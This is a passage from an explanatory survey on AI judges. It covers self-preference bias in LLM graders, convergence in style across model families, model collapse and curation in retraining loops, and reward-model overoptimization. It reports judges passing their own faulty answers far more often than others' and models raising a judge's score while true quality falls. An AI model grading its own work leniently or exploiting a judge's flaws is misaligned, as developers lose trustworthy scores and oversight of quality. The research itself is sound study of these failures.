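Twelve models from five families wrote answers and judged them. Two of the three benchmarks have requirements that a program can check. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions about form, and for LiveCodeBench the judges predicted whether code would pass each of 5,685 tests. The third, HealthBench, has 48,562 requirements for medical conversations, many of them subjective. The researchers used the majority verdict of five models as the reference for HealthBench.

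Pombal and colleagues looked only at requirements that an answer had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failures but only 1.9% of those of unrelated models, a ratio of about 20. The ratio was 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B, also from OpenAI, and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. On IFEval, eleven were above 1, but most of these differences could be due to chance. The HealthBench ratios ranged from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, which judged itself more strictly, to 1.54 for GPT-5. After adjusting for its general strictness, GPT-5 added 4.6 points out of 100 to its own HealthBench score.

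A strong programmer's mistakes may be harder to spot, which could inflate GPT-5's ratio. The researchers therefore compared GPT-5 with three other strong models, one at a time, using only tests that both models had failed. GPT-5 still judged its own failed attempts to be correct between 5 and 12 times as often as the other model's. These ratios are imprecise because each pair of models had only 209 to 247 such tests, but all three were clearly above 1.

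To look for causes, Pombal and colleagues recalculated the ratio for answers of similar length and similar perplexity. They also asked each judge whether it had written the answer. The length figures cover all twelve judges, but the others cover only the nine with public weights, which excludes GPT-5 and both Claude models.

| Answers compared | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
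| Shortest quarter of the judge's own answers | 1.07 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Longest quarter of the judge's own answers | 1.02 | 5.32 | 1.10 |
| Lowest-perplexity quarter of all answers | 0.94 | 1.48 | 1.03 |
| Own answers that the judge claimed | 1.16 | 1.88 | 1.01 |
| Own answers that the judge did not claim | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Self-preference rose with answer length on code and slightly on medical answers, perhaps because longer answers are harder to check. It did not rise with length on IFEval.

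If perplexity were the whole explanation, the ratio should fall to 1 among answers that are all familiar to the judge. In the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, it fell to 1 on IFEval and nearly to 1 on HealthBench, but stayed at 1.48 on code. The other three quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers for a reliable comparison. Even in the lowest quarter, the answers are only roughly matched for familiarity, because a judge's own may still be the most familiar.

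Whether a judge recognises an answer as its own best distinguishes biased verdicts from unbiased ones. On code, judges were lenient towards their own answers only when they said they had written them, and were slightly harsh towards those they didn't claim. But if models claim text that they rate highly, a judge would claim the code it thought was correct and disown the code it thought was faulty. The same difference in leniency would then appear even if recognition had no effect on the verdict.

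Judges also favoured related models. GPT-5 wrongly passed failed outputs from GPT-oss-120B about 12 times as often as those from unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B was more lenient towards GPT-5, with a ratio of 9.0, than towards itself. Some of that leniency is probably due to GPT-5's subtler mistakes. Still, a judge that favoured only its own text would not favour a related model's, unless it mistook that text for its own.

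A judge might also pass its own faulty code for a simpler reason. If it misread the problem when writing the program, it may misread it the same way when judging the program. Comparing the judge with another model only on tests they both failed doesn't rule this out, because the other model may have made a mistake that the judge doesn't share.

### Swapping and rewriting the words

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, changed the wording of answers directly. Their models read passages of about 4,200 words, answered a multiple-choice question on each and gave a short reason. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's. The researchers kept the pairs where exactly one answer was correct and focused on those where the judge's own answer was wrong.

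In one experiment, a separate model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. This made judges less able to recognise their own answers and more likely to choose the other answer when theirs was wrong and the other was correct. In four additional judges, accuracy on such pairs rose by about 3 to 7 percentage points. Mistral Small's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, so it still chose its own wrong answer about two times in three.

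Thirty people compared 500 answers before and after the swaps and found no difference in quality, and judges that had written neither answer changed their verdicts much less, so the swaps didn't work by making the answers worse. But they can't show whether the judge found the answer harder to recognise as its own, less familiar or both, because replacing a word that the model chose with one it didn't choose also makes the text less predictable to that model. Detectors of AI-written text rely on this effect.

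The same paper's coding results support the familiarity explanation. The researchers restyled code without changing its output. When Llama 3.3 70B judged its own faulty code against correct code from GPT-3.5, it picked the correct version 22.7% of the time before the restyling and 54.5% after it. Its ability to recognise its own code hardly changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%. It had therefore been preferring code that it mostly failed to identify as its own. These samples were small, and the restyling had no effect against some other models.

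Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the differences in style by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in its own words. If style were the only cause, the bias should have disappeared, but judges recognised their own answers more often and chose their own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng concluded that when style no longer differs, a judge goes by content and picks the answer that matches the one it would give, a cause they call "shared belief". Paraphrasing may also have weakened the rival's argument, since the judge was rewriting a case for a conclusion it had rejected.

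Another test pitted style against content by swapping the explanations, so that the rival's correct option came with reasoning the judge had written. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, while the two weaker ones moved further towards their original wrong answers. The stronger judges' shift suggests that familiar writing can outweigh an earlier conclusion, although those judges may also have written convincing arguments for the right answer.

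### Why models from different developers write alike

A judge can find text familiar even when a model from another family wrote it. Developers train on much of the same public web text, which now includes the output of other companies' models. Some also train on such output deliberately, as the Vicuna team did with ChatGPT conversations. Preference training can make models more alike too. If human raters and AI judges at several companies all reward tidy headings and a friendly opening, each company's model will use them more often.

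Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar different models' answers are. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers per request from each model. To score the similarity of any two answers, they used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For different pairs of models, the average similarity between answers to the same request ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 81%, and their advertisements for phone cases shared phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models.

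These percentages are less striking than they look, because much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request typically score 70% to 72% even when they express different ideas. Pairs of answers in the original study still passed 80% two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remained. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river.

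People might also choose a river, one of the oldest metaphors for time, but neither study has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but discarded it because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

The embedding scores are also a poor measure of writing style. Two answers by the same model to different requests scored 0.111, and two answers by different models scored 0.109. If the scores reflected a model's style, the first should be clearly higher. The Hivemind results are therefore better evidence that models share ideas and stock phrases than that they share a general style.

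Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with scores from AI judges. The judges' scores matched human ratings less well when people thought the answers were about equally good. Judges still ranked these answers, and because the answers differed little in quality, the judges' own preferences could have more influence on the ranking.

Studies of judges that read both images and text link this kind of favouritism more directly to shared ancestry. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 such models write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images and then score the captions. After the researchers adjusted the scores for each judge's strictness and each writer's quality, all 12 models favoured their own captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a picture of wood as beehives with a beekeeper beside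 them, and gave that caption full marks.

Models built on Alibaba's Qwen tended to favour one another, with positive scores in 9 of the 12 pairings of judge and writer. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors. One of them, LLaVA-NeXT, reuses LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that connects its image and language parts. The other learned partly from image descriptions that a LLaVA-NeXT model had written. Shared parts and data are a plausible cause, though Koyama and colleagues didn't retrain any model without them to check. They also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other despite coming from different companies. Because OpenAI hasn't published its training data, they couldn't tell whether the cause was shared data or similar design.

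Chen, Wang and colleagues likewise found that a judge's response style and the data used in its later training both affect its self-preference. A developer who picks a judge from another company to avoid family bias may therefore still get one trained on similar text.

### Which causes have support

The evidence for formatting as an explanation is the most direct, because Soumik changed the layout and kept the content the same. But formatting can't explain the effect of swapping two words, or the bias in one-sentence captions, which have no headings or bullet points.

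Familiarity explains both of those results, as well as judges' leniency towards related models. It is probably one cause of the bias, but not the only one, since judges still favoured their own code among the answers with the lowest perplexity. There is a strong case that judges favour text they recognise as their own when a label names the author. The case is weaker without a label, because a judge's guess about authorship also depends on how familiar and how good the text seems to it. The best available explanation for the bias that returned after paraphrasing is that judges agreed with the content.

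These causes can all affect a single verdict. A model that misreads a passage will write the wrong answer in its usual words and layout. When it judges that answer, the layout, words and conclusion will all be familiar to it. A developer can remove the formatting and reword the answer, but the judge will still agree with the wrong conclusion.

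## What happens when a judge selects the training data, round after round

A judge's preference that changes one verdict in twenty hardly matters to a developer who only wants a score, but it matters more when the verdicts decide which texts the next model trains on. That model writes more of the preferred kind of text, and the judge then selects from that model's output. Retraining itself also has effects, which are easiest to see in a loop without a judge.

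### Retraining without a judge

Suppose a program measures the heights of 100 people, fits a bell curve to them and discards the measurements. It then draws 100 invented heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and so on. The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, slightly underestimates the spread, because it measures distances from the sample's own average and not from the true one. With n samples, the expected variance (the average squared distance from the mean) shrinks every round:

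expected new variance = old variance × (n − 1) ÷ n

With 100 samples the factor is 0.99, so after 100 rounds about 37% of the original variance remains on average across runs. The median is lower, about 13%, because a few runs keep much more variance and raise the average.

*Model collapse* is the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on model output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early stage, in which a model loses rare cases, from a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. Suppose a program fits a bell curve to people's heights, draws new heights from that curve, fits another curve to them, and repeats. The very tall and the very short disappear first. The paper proves that the curve's variance falls to zero even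 if the program corrects its variance estimates so that they are right on average. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance, so losses outweigh gains in a typical run. The proof assumes that every round uses the same number of samples, all drawn from the previous round's curve.

Text has the same problem. If a phrase occurs in one of every 10,000 texts, a random sample of 10,000 texts has more than a one-in-three chance of missing it. A model that learned only from a sample without the phrase, and copied the sample's frequencies exactly, would never write it. Shumailov and colleagues also list errors that arise when a model is too simple to represent its data or when its training is imperfect.

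They also tested a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. After training on the real articles, its perplexity on held-out text was 34. When each later model trained only on its predecessor's output, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each round also included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

Models trained in a loop can become more accurate while their output loses variety. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, trained a small GPT-style model from scratch, 50 times in a row, on logical expressions such as "not (True and False)". All the original expressions evaluated to True, so a program could check every output. About 20% of the first model's expressions were wrong. When each model trained only on the previous one's output, all the expressions were correct by generation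 6. By generation 39, the model wrote the same expression every time.

When the researchers started with expressions that all evaluated to False, the loop moved towards 100% False in the same way, so the models hadn't become better at logic. When they started with an even mixture, one of five runs moved quickly towards True, one moved quickly towards False, one drifted slowly towards True and two stayed balanced over ten generations. Without a judge, the loop amplified whatever was already common, and when the mixture was even, the direction of any change was random. Most of the 50-generation results come from single runs.

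### Keeping the original data

In these experiments, new text mostly replaced old text, but developers more often add new text to what they already have. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using language models of 9 to 125 million parameters. The models were trained on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the starting data was model-written. The models got worse at predicting the original stories when each new batch of text replaced the last, but stayed as good or improved slightly when the batches were added to the original stories.

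Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Each batch of data carries random errors from the model that generated it. If each new batch replaces all earlier data, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the batches accumulate, the batch from round i is only 1/i of the data and adds about 1/i² as much squared error. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, the total error stays bounded however many rounds follow.

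Making the dataset larger each round isn't enough to stop errors from building up. If the latest model writes the entire dataset from scratch each time, the added errors sum to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no upper limit. In tests, language models trained this way still got worse, though more slowly.

A model can still get worse even when there is a limit on its error. In the same paper, image models trained on accumulated data got slowly worse and lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. Briesch and colleagues also found that fresh data slowed the loss of variety without stopping it. In a growing dataset, variety fell by about 36% when at most 1% of each addition was fresh, and by about 11% when a quarter was.

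### What selection adds

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies loops in which someone chooses what the next model learns from. In its example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, users pick a favourite, and the favourites end up in training sets. The same mathematics applies when an AI judge picks from several candidate answers.

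In each round, the current model writes K candidates. Each has a reward r, which here stands for the judge's score, taste included. The judge picks a candidate with a probability proportional to e^r, so higher scores win more often but not always. The next model trains only on the picks. If p(x) is the probability that the current model writes text x, the probability for the next model is:

new p(x) = p(x) × average of [K × e^r(x) ÷ sum of e^r over all K candidates]

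With many candidates, the sum is close to K times the model's average value of e^r. The two Ks cancel, which leaves a simpler update:

new p(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) ÷ average of e^r

Each round multiplies each text's probability by e^r, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. After t rounds with the same judge, the factor is e^(t × r). Reinforcement learning produces the same result when the penalty for departing from the starting model has a weight of 1/t.

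Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises each round by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by the maximum of e^r. The average therefore keeps rising as long as the model writes texts with different rewards. Eventually it reaches the maximum, and the variance of the reward falls to zero. If the starting model had some chance of writing top-scoring texts, the final model writes only those, in the same relative proportions as the starting model did.

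The proof requires a fixed reward with an upper limit, a starting model that sometimes writes texts close to that limit, and new models that reproduce the selected data exactly. If a judge gave every correct answer the same score, the model could keep the full range of correct answers, so the proof doesn't imply that all texts become identical. Variety disappears where the judge scores some texts higher than others, whether because they are better or because they suit the judge's taste.

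### Two equally good styles

Suppose a model writes half its answers with bullet points and half in plain prose, and the two styles are equally good. The judge prefers bullet points and gives them a reward advantage of 0.2. Given one answer of each style, the judge would pick the bullet points 55% of the time. With many candidates, each round multiplies the odds of bullet points by e^0.2, or about 1.22.

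| Rounds of selection | Share with bullet points, many candidates | Share with bullet points, two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 52% |
| 5 | 73% | 62% |
| 10 | 88% | 73% |
| 20 | 98% | 88% |

The average reward rises throughout, although the answers are no better. With only two candidates, the change takes about twice as long because both answers often have the same style, so the judge's preference for a style can't affect which one it picks.

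The style the judge likes less still declines when answers also differ in quality. If both styles contain the same mixture of good and bad answers, selecting for quality multiplies both by the same amount, and with many candidates the shares are the same as in the table. The model would then improve while losing its plain prose, and a developer might credit the bullet points for the improvement.

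Some judges have much stronger preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown in Soumik's test corresponds to a reward advantage of at least 2.0, enough to raise a style's share from 50% to 88% in one round with many candidates. A judge that always picked its favoured style when it was available would raise the share even faster, from 50% to 94% in one round with four candidates, however slight its preference.

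Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In each round, they kept 2,500 of the 50,000 images the model produced. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the image contained an aeroplane, nearly all the images showed aeroplanes within ten rounds. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. Although that rule doesn't specify a preferred class, the class sizes became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. An AI judge with a neutral criterion could skew a dataset in the same way, though the paper has no experiments on language models.

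### When the judge accepts or rejects each sample

Developers also use judges as filters that pass or reject samples one at a time. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed such filters in linear regression, where the model estimates a single correct set of numbers from noisy data. The judge has its own approximation of those numbers, which it never reveals. It accepts any sample close enough to what its approximation predicts, and the next model trains only on accepted samples.

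Filtering can help early on, when the first model has seen little real data and its estimate is noisy. Rejecting samples far from the judge's answer removes some of that noise, but also pulls the estimate towards the judge's answer. The error after one round has three parts:

error = noise from the new samples + noise left from the first estimate + (bias from the judge)²

More accepted samples reduce the first part, and filtering reduces the second. So the round is an improvement if the judge is accurate enough and accepts enough samples.

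Over many rounds, the model converges on the judge's answer. Yi and colleagues proved that the distance between the model's answer and the judge's shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, apart from sampling noise, which fades if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. A stricter judge speeds up convergence but doesn't change the final answer. The theorem assumes that the judge never changes, that the correct answer lies within the judge's plausible range, and that the samples follow a fixed set of independent directions.

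In an invented example, the correct value is 10, the judge's value is 11 and the first model's estimate is 8. If each round halves the distance to the judge's value, the estimates are 8, 9.5, 10.25, 10.6 and 10.8, approaching 11. The error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds and then rises towards 1. The judge accepts a larger share of the samples every round, so its pass rate doesn't show that the model was closest to the correct value after round two.

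If the model also starts at 11, perhaps because it and the judge learned from the same source, filtering leaves it there. The samples become less noisy, but the error of 1 remains.

Yi and colleagues confirmed in simulated regressions that the model drifts towards the judge's answer. They then trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times, each time on the 10% of its images that a judge rated most realistic. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. With a judge trained on 60,000 real images, the model reached an FID of 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000. With weaker judges, image quality stopped improving early or got worse.

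Their language experiment supports the early gains but doesn't test a biased judge. SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, summarised news articles for 15 rounds and trained on the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with reference summaries. Its scores rose and then levelled off. Without filtering, they hardly changed. The filter used the reference summaries, which the test treated as the right answers.

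Even a perfect judge can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, also studied linear regression, with a judge that measures every sample's error exactly and rejects samples above a threshold. A lower threshold gives more accurate samples but fewer of them. Developers often update only some of a model's parameters in training to save computing power. In that case, the model's error falls and then rises as the threshold is lowered.

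Some randomness in the generated answers can also help. Without it, the judge mostly accepts samples that the model already gets right, so the model learns little from them. With enough randomness and a tight threshold, repeated rounds of full retraining shrink the original error by a constant factor each time. The theorem assumes that the judge is accurate, though, and a developer whose judge is a related model can't take that for granted.

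### Why accumulated data stops helping

Accumulating data protects a loop from random errors but not from a judge's bias, which isn't random. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied the bell curve with a judge that keeps the samples closest to its own ideal. Without selection, a loop that adds 100 samples a round to its original data would keep about 98% of its expected variance, however long it ran. Selection moves the average to the judge's ideal and reduces the variance to zero, even though the original data stay in the pool.

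Random errors in different batches partly cancel, but a biased judge shifts every batch in the same direction. The original data also make up a shrinking share of the pool. The variance collapses quickly at first and then slowly, falling at least as fast as some negative power of the number of rounds. The proof assumes that the data are normally distributed, that there is a single ideal, and that selection leads towards it from the starting point.

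Qiao and colleagues were concerned that institutions such as hospitals may check synthetic data against only their own patients. They tested this with images, using ten unrepresentative reference sets. After ten rounds, a filter that kept the images closest to the average of its reference set did worse than random selection on two of three collections, with FIDs of 116 against 106 and 111 against 95. On the third, a set of faces, it did better (87 against 96), perhaps because even an unrepresentative set of faces has the basic features of a face. Combining information from all ten reference sets reduced the three FIDs to between 65 and 71. The filters failed because each used too narrow a reference, so a judge from outside the loop can also cause collapse if it recognises only part of what is good.

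### A fixed share of original data

The original data work better if they remain a fixed share of every round's training set. Suppose the original answers are half bullet points and half plain prose, and the judge again gives bullet points an advantage of 0.2. Applying the many-candidate update until the shares stop changing gives these results:

| Original answers in each training set | Final share with bullet points |
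|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 25% | 63% |
| 50% | 55% |

Both styles survive, but the judge's preference still shifts the balance between them. Ferbach and colleagues proved more generally that with a fixed share of original data, the average of e^r, where r is the reward, stays above its starting level. If that share is large enough, the model also can't move far from the original data. In their image experiment, which used the classifier's confidence as the reward, a mixture with two-thirds real images kept the ten classes in roughly equal proportions while the reward rose.

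Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, proved that the loop settles into a single stable state if the share of original data exceeds (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of candidates. That is more than half with two candidates and more than three quarters with four. Whether the loop always settles with less original data is an open question. With unlimited candidates, a different proof allows much smaller shares, as in the table.

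Without any original data, the final state can depend on tiny changes in the reward. An even split between two styles lasts indefinitely if their rewards are equal, but a style with an advantage of just 0.001 eventually takes over completely. It needs nearly 3,000 rounds to reach a 95% share. Zhao and colleagues support these results with proofs, not experiments.

### Several raters or judges

Zhao and colleagues found that this takeover still happens when many people or models with different tastes do the judging, if their differences act as independent noise on each candidate's score, as if a different rater had scored each one. The noise averages out, leaving one combined reward for each text, and the loop converges on the texts with the highest combined reward.

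Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied an arrangement in which a single preference governs each comparison. One reward, r1, decides with probability q, and a conflicting reward, r2, decides the rest of the time. With many candidates the update is:

new p(x) = p(x) × [q × e^r1(x) ÷ average of e^r1 + (1 − q) × e^r2(x) ÷ average of e^r2]

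The separate averages protect the rarer style. Suppose one judge prefers bullet points and the other plain prose. As bullet points become common, most candidates already satisfy the first judge, so it has less effect on the mix of styles. Plain prose becomes rare, so the second judge strongly favours the few examples it sees. The two pressures balance while both styles exist.

Falahati and colleagues proved that when the two judges' preferences differ enough, each judge's preferred style ends up with a share close to the share of comparisons that judge decides. The reward variance then stays above zero. They relate this split to the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of a fair compromise, with each side weighted by its influence. The proof requires that the starting model sometimes writes what each judge likes best, that these two groups of texts don't overlap, and that the share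 of all other texts shrinks every round.

Weak or unequal preferences can still lead to collapse. If each judge gives its favoured style an advantage of 0.2, both styles survive only when each judge decides more than about 45% of the comparisons, so at a 60–40 split the minority judge's style disappears. If the advantages are 2.0, both styles survive as long as the minority judge decides more than about 12%.

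The experiments show a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, Falahati and colleagues rewarded different classes of picture and measured variety by entropy, which would be 2.30 if all ten classes were equally common. Entropy ended at 0.03 with a single preference and 1.10 with two equally influential ones, but at only 0.04 when the influence was split 70–30. With five equal preferences it ended at 1.69, about what five equally common classes would give. Alternating between judges therefore mainly preserves what at least one of them rewards, and a style that none of them likes can still disappear.

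Falahati and colleagues also retrained GPT-2 under two preferences for answer length. Answer lengths stayed more varied when the two targets were further apart, as the theory predicts. Length is easy to measure and the targets conflicted by design, so this result doesn't show whether a panel of AI judges would differ enough in their preferences to preserve variety. Four of the five judges in Soumik's test clearly preferred markdown. Alternating among those four would change how fast plain prose disappeared but wouldn't prevent it from disappearing.

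All these theorems also assume that the judges stay the same. If a developer replaces the judge with each new model, the reward changes every round, and each new judge has learned from text that the previous one selected. In the one-number example, the judge's value of 11 would no longer be a fixed endpoint. The judge and the model could move together, and without outside data nothing would draw either back to 10.

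## What a model learns when a judge supplies its reward

A developer who uses a judge to select training data can read the selected texts before training on them. In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores change the target model directly, and the changed model writes the next batch of answers. The scores often come from a *reward model*, a judge trained on many comparisons to give each answer a single number. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes modern practice as many rounds in which a model writes new answers, a reward model or an LLM judge scores them, and training shifts the model towards the higher-scoring ones.

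### One training step

In GRPO, a widely used method, the target writes several answers to the same prompt and the judge scores each one. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Suppose four answers to the tenant's question about the deposit score 8, 6, 6 and 4. The average is 6, so the first answer becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the middle two have no effect. If the judge gave all four answers a 9, the scores would have no effect on the target, because training uses only the differences between them.

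Whatever else the high-scoring answers have in common spreads with them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a rule for this, which turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an answer has a certain trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the answer's probability after the training step divided by its probability before:

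change in the share of answers with the trait = covariance of ω and s

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait gain more probability than answers without it. Suppose the assistant has ten equally likely answers for the tenant, five of them tidy. Four of the tidy answers and one of the untidy ones leave out the warning that the law varies by place. If the judge rewards tidiness, a training step might multiply the probability of each tidy answer by 1.2 and of each untidy answer by 0.8. The share of answers without the warning then rises from 50% to 56%, even though the judge did not consider the warning when scoring.

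Soubki and colleagues tested the rule on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt suggested an answer, which was correct for 10% to 90% of the questions, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. On 512 test questions with wrong suggestions, the rule closely matched the measured change in how much the suggestions swayed the model. In a simulation, traits became more common if they were associated with high reward and less common if they were associated with low reward. But the rule gives the change only in traits that someone has thought to measure, so a developer who never counts missing warnings won't see them become more common.

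### Loops in which models supply the feedback

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, applied this kind of training with a model's judgments about harm in place of people's. The feedback model supplied probabilities as well as choices, so if it put a 70% chance on answer A being less harmful, the preference model learned to predict 70%. People still wrote the principles and compared answers for helpfulness, so the model replaced only part of the human input. Even so, Bai and colleagues found that too much training made the assistant harsh towards users, or made it add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

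RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* contrasts Anthropic's 2022 list of principles with a later document that explains who Claude should be and why. Anthropic confirmed that it had also trained models directly to follow the later document, which was a second use for its written principles.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model both to write answers and to judge them. They first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and model-written sample gradings, keeping only the gradings that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote several answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five using a written rubric. Training made the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. The improved model wrote and scored the next batch, so each round of training also changed the judge.

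After two such rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. GPT-4 judged those comparisons, so the gain doesn't depend on the model's scoring of its own answers. But the average answer also grew from about 1,100 characters to 2,550, and some of the gain may reflect a preference for longer answers. The model also became a slightly better judge, with its choices agreeing with human rankings 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%.

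### Gains that people and answer keys confirmed

Rewards from a related judge can produce real improvements. In the Constitutional AI experiment, crowdworkers found the models trained on AI feedback less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained two copies of a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to summarise online posts, one on human preferences and the other on the preferences of a larger PaLM 2. People preferred the human-trained copy's summaries to the starting model's 73% of the time, and the AI-trained copy's 71% of the time. When they compared the two copies directly, they split evenly. In a test on conversations, raters judged 88% of replies harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback and 64% before either.

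These gains are possible because choosing the best of several answers is often easier than writing it. A model that gives a good answer one time in four can improve a great deal if it can usually pick out the good one.

A model can even improve without a separate judgment of quality. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a Qwen math model answer each problem many times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. The model's accuracy on a US competition exam more than doubled, even though training had not used the correct answers. The method works when the most common answer is usually right. If the model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, the reward reinforces that mistake.

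The evidence on broader alignment is less direct. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios could improve traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), with gains on several alignment benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, including gains in subject areas left out of training. They got much weaker results on other models, and suspect their synthetic data was not good enough for those models or that newer models had less room to improve. Benchmarks for such traits often rely on AI judges themselves, so these gains need more checking than gains measured by human comparisons or exams.

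### Why the score can rise while quality falls

Optimising a model against an imperfect judge doesn't improve it indefinitely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a developer optimises too far. Human labels would have cost too much, so an OpenAI reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its scores defined true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels to imitate its choices. Gao and colleagues then optimised a target model against one of the smaller judges and tracked its scores from both that judge and the 6-billion-parameter model.

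They used two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the target writes n answers and the judge picks one, with no further training. The other was reinforcement learning. To measure how far either method had moved the target, they used the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become since the start. It is zero if nothing has changed. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality, R, follows these curves:

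best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α measures how much early optimisation improves true quality, and β measures how quickly further optimisation erodes that gain. Both depend on the judge. The curves rise to a peak and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

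The small judge's own score, by contrast, grows roughly in proportion to d. The table shows an invented case with α = 1 and β = 0.25, in which the judge's score is 1.2 × d.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

A developer who saw only the judge's score would prefer the last row, which is hardly better than choosing from four answers.

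Gao and colleagues offer two main explanations for the gap, one of which is noise. If the judge's score is true quality plus random error, the top-scoring answer got its score partly from quality and partly from error. When quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, only half of each extra point of score is quality. Such noise makes the gains smaller than they look, but it can't make true quality fall.

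Quality falls when the target model produces answers unlike those the judge learned from. Suppose longer answers were better in all the judge's examples because they contained more information. The judge learns that longer is better, and at first this rule works well enough. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the examples. The extra length is padding, but the judge's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues think β mostly measures this effect.

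Larger judges and more comparisons reduced the problem, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A target with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, a common safeguard, had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early. Gao and colleagues also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, retraining the judge on fresh labels at k evenly spaced points adds β × d × log k to the final quality. The fresh labels have to come from the source that defines quality.

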